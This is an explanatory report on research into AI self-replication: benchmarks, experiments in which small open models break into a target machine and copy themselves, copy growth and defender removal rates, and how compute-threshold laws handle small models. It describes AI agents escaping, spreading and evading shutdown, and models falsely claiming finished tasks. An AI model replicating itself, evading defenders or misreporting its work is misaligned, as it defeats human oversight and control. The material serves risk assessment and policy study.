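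To earn money, a model has to find customers, deliver work and recover from mistakes, and to resist shutdown it has to notice what defenders are doing and respond. These are long tasks in which many actions cannot be undone. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the cheap model Flash fell furthest behind Opus on tasks of this kind.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests these abilities separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining the weights, deploying copies on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. In one task, a model must open a cloud account with simulated email verification. In another, it must set up copies across a network, and the task also tests whether a copy can then do the same. All the tasks run in a closed environment, with simulated outside services where possible.

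AISI first tested seven frontier models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. Each model had ten attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts would reach 50% this way, and a real intruder might not get ten attempts before being noticed.

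The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, but that may change, since AISI expected better image generators to help. The models also had trouble with realistic defences around weights and with setting up copies that kept running.

AISI reported a similar pattern in the five best models of the third quarter of 2025, which did well at obtaining computing power and money but worse at deploying copies and keeping access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

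A model can score well on separate tasks and still have a low chance of completing all of them. With a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it completes all four only 13% of the time. AISI therefore treats failure on the tasks as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but does not treat success as evidence that it can. Failures also need careful interpretation, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

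### Claims that small models have replicated

RepliBench's published scores are for frontier models, so they are of little use for estimating minimum size. Experiments on open models are more useful, but several supplied the model with much of what it would have to find on its own after escaping.

Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, replicated in 70% of trials. Pan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had given the model direct access to the target machine. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an essay on an earlier claim from Fudan University, accepts that the system copied its weights and software and adapted to errors, but finds it did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

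The minimum size of a model that can copy itself depends largely on how self-replication is defined. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. An agent can meet this definition without finding or paying for the machines. In one of the framework's scenarios, the agent must keep a service running as demand changes, and starting more copies is an ordinary way to do that.

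In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade went further by making the agent break into the target first. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model that did the work | GPUs needed to run a copy | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 A100 | 36% | 0 of 25 |
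| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 A100 | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 H100s, for the Qwen model it installed | 97% | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The 27-billion-parameter model did better than the 122-billion-parameter one, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. Leaving out refusals raises the success rate of the larger Qwen model, which refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a copy in only 7% of all attempts.

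The researchers set up much of the task in advance. They instructed the agent to replicate and named the target in the prompt. The target had one easily exploited flaw, no further defences, and login details that real web applications rarely expose. It also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request, whether or not it could make another copy. In a stricter test, where the agent also had to launch the copy's own attempt on the next target, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

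Still, the copies could continue the process. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the four machines were on three continents. The researchers gave it a single prompt and did not intervene. The staged task therefore needs a model of at most 27 billion parameters, but it did not include finding GPU servers, earning money or surviving a defender's response.

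Claude's result is also different, because it installed an open Qwen model instead of its own weights. A closed model could in principle avoid the egress limit this way. The replacement would have the instructions it was given, but it would lack Claude's abilities and might not share any goals Claude had acquired in training.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic studied cheap household devices instead of servers. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

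*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one of those tests, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound because the test left out an authentication step, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, adds that GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 itself has 753 billion, so the model that fitted on the devices was about a hundredth the size of the one that had shown it could spread a model.

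Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their historical rate. Going from 753 billion parameters to 30 billion takes about 4.6 halvings, or 16 to 33 months at the rates found earlier for general ability. But Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched GLM-5.2's index score within two months, so their forecast is plausible. It is less clear whether small models can catch up as quickly on a long chain of practical steps.

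### How many copies fit on the same hardware

Suppose an escaped model controls 100 servers, each with eight H100 cards and 640 gigabytes of memory. The next table compares Kimi K3, the open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to a compressed version and two much smaller open models from other developers. It again uses DeepSWE scores as a proxy for ability. The rents are based on Air and colleagues' price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s.

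| Model | Memory per copy | Copies on 100 servers | Rent per copy per day | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as released, about 4 bits | 1,420 GB, plus context | 33 | $1,440–2,300 | 68.5% |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits | 875 GB, plus context | 50 | $960–1,540 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B at 2.5 bits | 14.4 GB with 92,000 tokens | 4,000 | $12–19 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 1B at 4 bits | about 1 GB with a short context | 64,000 | about $1 | not tested |

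Compressing Kimi K3 further adds few copies because Moonshot AI already releases it at about 4 bits per weight. Switching to a 27-billion-parameter model gives about 120 times as many copies as the released version of Kimi K3. If every copy attempted one DeepSWE task, the copies of the small model would solve about 1,640 tasks and the copies of Kimi K3 about 23. However, running 4,000 copies of the small model doesn't help with a task it can never solve.

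Counting copies also understates what a large model can do. One loaded set of weights can serve many conversations at once, so 33 copies of Kimi K3 could run far more than 33 agents. The number of separate copies matters more for shutting the model down, because defenders have to find each one.

The models at the bottom of the table lose a great deal of ability. Saxton ran the Gemma model, a 768-megabyte file, on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model like this could run almost anywhere, but it would struggle to do paid work reliably or to keep running if an administrator was determined to remove it.

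Zhou and Freeman's hardware experiment shows the same trade-off on consumer devices. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, writing the 92,000 tokens in a median DeepSWE context would take 2.7 days. GLM-5.2 would need more than 430 boxes at the same number of parameters per box.

华尔街见闻 considers how many copies could run on a network the size of Kimwolf, which has more than 2 million hijacked devices. At 15 devices per copy, 2 million devices could hold 133,000 copies. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 H100s. Multiplying 133,000 by the measured speed gives only 52,000 tokens per second, so the higher figure requires faster copies.

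Such copies would also be fragile. If each box is switched on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on only 46% of the time. Spare boxes could replace any that are off, but they would reduce the number of copies.

### Few and visible, or many and scattered

Some argue that large weights and scarce hardware would keep escaped copies few and easy to find. A copy of Kimi K3 occupies three servers that cost roughly $300,000 each, and their owner is likely to notice it. Its file is 1.42 terabytes, all of which must be sent to move the model. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding ones a model could break into is probably the main bottleneck. They also list signs defenders can look for, such as large file transfers and unusual GPU use, though ordinary AI work produces these too.

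Others argue that smaller models and spare consumer hardware are removing this protection. Air and colleagues point out that the 27-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on consumer graphics cards, which are far more common than data-centre servers. Each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report they cite. Once copies run on many people's machines, nobody can switch them all off from one place.

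How fast a population grows depends on how quickly copies are made and removed. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double over a period of days. With a doubling time of three days, the population grows by 26% a day, and defenders have to remove more than 21% of the copies each day to shrink it. If none were removed and suitable devices did not run out, one copy would become 131,000 in 51 days. Growth would be considerably slower if copies took longer to find each new device.

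The two positions are partly about different models. The hardware argument still looks strong for models near the frontier, because each copy needs several servers or hundreds of household devices. It is already weak for models of around 27 billion parameters, which are limited mostly by their skill at long tasks and the shortage of easy targets. Better training could improve that skill without making the model file larger.

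A scattered population of copies could be hard to remove and still have little computing power. By the article's estimate, 2 million hijacked devices would do the work of five H100 servers, which anyone with a valid account could rent for $100 to $160 an hour. The hijacked devices could cause trouble in other ways, as ordinary botnets do, but that danger does not depend on a language model.

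## What small models mean for compute thresholds

Guarding weights and searching for escaped copies both deal with models that already exist. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have tried to act earlier by requiring extra precautions for certain models, chosen mainly by how much computation went into training them. Training computation grows with the number of parameters, so a small model can stay below the legal threshold even after very long training.

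### The computation behind a small model

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for that token count.

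A model with 27 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 58% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 6% of the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. The developer could extend training to 62 trillion tokens before crossing the EU threshold and to 617 trillion before crossing the state threshold.

| Model trained on 36 trillion tokens | File at 4 bits | Training computation |
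|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 trillion, of which 32 billion active | 500 GB | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 billion, all active | 50 GB | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 500 billion, all active | 250 GB | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The trillion-parameter model has the largest file in the table, but its training compute is still below the EU's threshold. The formula leaves out the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, and generating them takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Compressing a finished model adds very little compute.

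### What the laws cover

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion.

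The guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" and allow exceptions to the lower threshold in both directions. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. A small but dangerous model could therefore come under the strict rules, but only after the Commission had noticed it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now uses the same two thresholds, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

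Most small models derive from larger ones, so a good deal depends on how each law treats derived models.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer modifies the model | Still the same model, with the same duties | Later training adds to the original total |
| Somebody else fine-tunes it | New duties only if this takes more than a third of the original computation | The original training appears to count toward the total |
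| Somebody trains a student on its answers | Producing the answers counts, but apparently not training the teacher | No rule for the teacher's computation |
| Somebody compresses it | No separate rule | No separate rule |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the guidelines that set the EU's rule for the original developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the one-third test a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. For the 27-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original computation is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to retrain it on 12 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model for a week, or compressing the file to 2.5 bits per weight, takes far less computation.

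Distillation is the larger gap in compute thresholds. A recital of the AI Act counts "synthetic data generation" as part of training, which should cover the compute a teacher model uses to generate answers for the student. But generating answers takes relatively little compute. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters can generate a trillion tokens with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the EU's threshold. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much.

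New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment signed on March 27, 2026 removed this clause.

The clause would have covered some small models and missed others. If an H100 card performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2.50 to $4 an hour, training the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost $10 million to $16 million, so the clause would have covered a student trained this way on a frontier model's output. But DeepSeek trained its R1 students by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 examples. At 10,000 tokens per example, the 32-billion-parameter student would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost less than $5,000. A cost limit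 high enough to exempt ordinary businesses therefore also exempts the cheapest way to make a capable small model.

### RAND's study of low-compute models

In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper from January 2026, Puri argued that rules of this kind leave serious gaps for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri first measured how fast such models were improving, using scores for more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each score is the average of six benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date, Puri recorded the 25th percentile of the sizes of the models above a given score. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year, close to the rate in the densing law.

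A score of 35% is modest, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to these benchmarks. The measure also depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good small model, the 25th percentile falls even though no smaller model has reached the score.

Puri then estimated the computation behind four kinds of harmful campaign: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, a political botnet, voice-cloning fraud and fake nude images used for extortion. Puri based the scale of each on a past case or on reports of such crimes. The botnet, for example, was modelled on one that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. Puri split each campaign into the text, images and speech it required and measured the computation needed to generate them on a V100, an older data-centre GPU.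 Puri then ran thousands of simulations with different volumes of content and amounts of time available. These could not determine how large a model the work needs, so Puri also varied the model size, from 2 to 30 billion parameters. To allow for missing steps and more efficient software, Puri widened the range of results tenfold at both ends.

For every campaign, a single V100 or the M2 Ultra chip in an Apple desktop was enough for much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, exceeded the highest estimates. US export controls cover neither the V100 nor the M2 Ultra.

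Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reported that each use needs more computation than any campaign. The paper's figures do not support this for all five. Under the paper's assumptions, generating the botnet's posts would take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token.

| Work | Computation |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP |
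| Screening a day of email at a company of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Object recognition for four hours of driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Political botnet | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Training a recommendation engine | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The overlap is still enough to support Puri's main argument. A limit on computing power tight enough to stop the botnet would also stop the protein researchers and the company training a recommendation engine, and these legitimate users would reach the limit first.

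That argument applies to limits on running models, such as controls on chips. It applies less directly to training thresholds, because the botnet needs less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and its operator trains nothing. But lowering a training threshold has a similar drawback. To cover a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the threshold would have to be below 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would also cover many companies and university groups that train models for harmless purposes.

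Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns well, though there is some evidence for parts of them. In one experiment the paper cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But the paper's simulation covers only generating content. Criminals also need accounts, a way to collect money and a way to avoid detection, and these may be harder to obtain than a graphics card. Most of the harms also fall well short of the mass deaths in the laboratories' definitions, so the study provides little evidence about the minimum size of a model that could cause harm on that scale.

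### The case for a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a threshold only has to identify the few developers who are likely to reach a new capability first, and that more careful tests can then measure the danger more precisely. The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. A developer can also calculate this number before training starts, when no capability test is possible.

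Critics reply that compute is becoming a worse predictor of risk. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. The fall in required model size suggests that general models now need less compute too.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish lent support to the criticism when he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the change to affect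 its own models more than most other developers'.

backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may already be out of date. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, the threshold covers models at the very top of the range but misses those just below them.

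The dispute is partly about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers has to track how much computation they use, and Anthropic's 10²⁵ would do that for now. To catch every model with a given capability, a threshold has to fall each time training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ has to drop to about 10²⁴ after two years and 10²³ after four. By then it would cover ordinary models with a billion parameters, most of which would be harmless.

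### How capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why the first kind of threshold can remain useful while small models improve. The paper combines cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one quantity, the performance that a given sum of money buys. As this quantity rises, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the largest investors, gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Existing capabilities therefore spread to more people while the largest investors move on to new ones.

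Suppose a dollar buys three times as much effective training each year. A leading developer spends $1 billion on a model, while a mid-sized company can spend $100 million and a small group $1 million. The company can match the leader's first model after 2.1 years and the small group after 6.3 years. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a thousand times as much effective training as it did at the start. Dangerous capabilities should appear first in the leader's models, then in the company's and then in the small group's, so watching the leader should give the earliest warning.

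The leader's advantage need not last. More computation may eventually stop improving performance on a task, as happened with digit recognition in the early 2000s, when classifiers passed 99% accuracy. Once this happens, smaller developers catch up, and a defender with more money no longer has a better model, though it can still run more copies. But leaders tend to increase their spending and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap.

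The model also assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. This is its weakest assumption for small models, because most of their users download the weights. Pilz and colleagues recognise that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. If the weights were published, the small group in the example would not have to wait six years, and it would need only enough hardware to run the downloaded model.

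### Using the delay to prepare defences

If capabilities appear first in a few places and spread later, governments can use the time in between to prepare. Pilz and colleagues propose that leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they find. Governments can then restrict other things an attacker would need, such as certain laboratory equipment, or pay developers to build defensive tools with their stronger models. Developers can also give selected researchers access to a model without publishing its weights, which slows the capability's spread.

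Defenders probably have little time to prepare. Open models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks after 4 to 7 months, and models that fit on one consumer graphics card have matched frontier models' general benchmark scores after 6 to 12 months. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the update in that time, but a hospital that has to replace its medical devices probably needs longer.

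Some of this time also passes before anyone knows about the danger. A developer may discover a capability only after releasing the model, or never test for it. If the model stays below the legal threshold, the duties that would have prompted testing may not apply. Setting the threshold too high can therefore leave dangerous capabilities undetected, even if only a handful of frontier models fall below it.

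Preparation works better against some threats than others. Pilz and colleagues note that a good protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. They conclude that governments may have to stop some capabilities from spreading, and suggest preparing measures such as moratoria on specific research. A moratorium would have to take effect before the first release.

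### Alternatives to counting operations

A capability test measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and a model's small size doesn't help it pass. Puri notes that tests go out of date, require expert staff and give developers a reason to make a model perform badly on purpose. There are also too many small models to test. The leaderboard alone had more than 5,000, and anyone can fine-tune a model after it has passed. Regulators could test widely used base models and retest them after fine-tuning, but they would miss models that are trained and kept private.

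Duties based on company size are easy to check and spare small businesses. California and New York apply a size test on top of the compute threshold, so a startup's small model falls under both limits. A large company's small model is also exempt, unless the law counts it as derived from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on revenue alone would cover the large company's small models but not the startup's.

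Limits on hardware work best against large training runs and large numbers of copies. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the biggest clusters would let governments monitor the most advanced models and respond quickly to large-scale misuse. Such oversight would miss a single small model, because it runs on laptops and gaming cards people already own. Puri accepts that hardware limits would help where harm grows with scale, as with mass surveillance, but doubts they would help against a modest botnet or a pathogen that has to be designed only once.

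Restricting open release is the most direct way to keep small models from spreading, if the rule covers them as well as large ones. It would also keep outsiders from pruning or quantizing a large model into a small one. It would not affect weights already online or prevent distillation through a public interface or theft. It would also hinder researchers and small companies that depend on open models for legitimate work.

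### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the quality of training instead of the amount. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require developers to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

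Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

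Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as a measure because it falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model with the same computation, while the FLOP count stays the same. It would therefore reflect much of the progress that McCandlish described.

Comparing developers is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 1 nat per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference, but not differences in training data.

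Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own curve and described three drawbacks of the measure. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes place after the initial training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

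Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. The third objection is that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

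Open models also provide some support for the first objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their capability rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, particularly once a limit gave developers a reason to put all their effort into later training.

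Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal is good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development. They would accept perplexity as one part of a wider system. Kaplan likewise wants to add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A small model would escape a perplexity limit more easily than a compute threshold. The limit is meant for the models that predict text best, and the distillation experiments indicate that a network with few parameters cannot become one of them, however long it trains. But a small model that predicts text poorly in general can still be good at one demanding skill, as VibeThinker-3B is at mathematics. Compression also usually raises perplexity a little, so a compressed copy of a prohibited model could be permitted while keeping most of the original's abilities.
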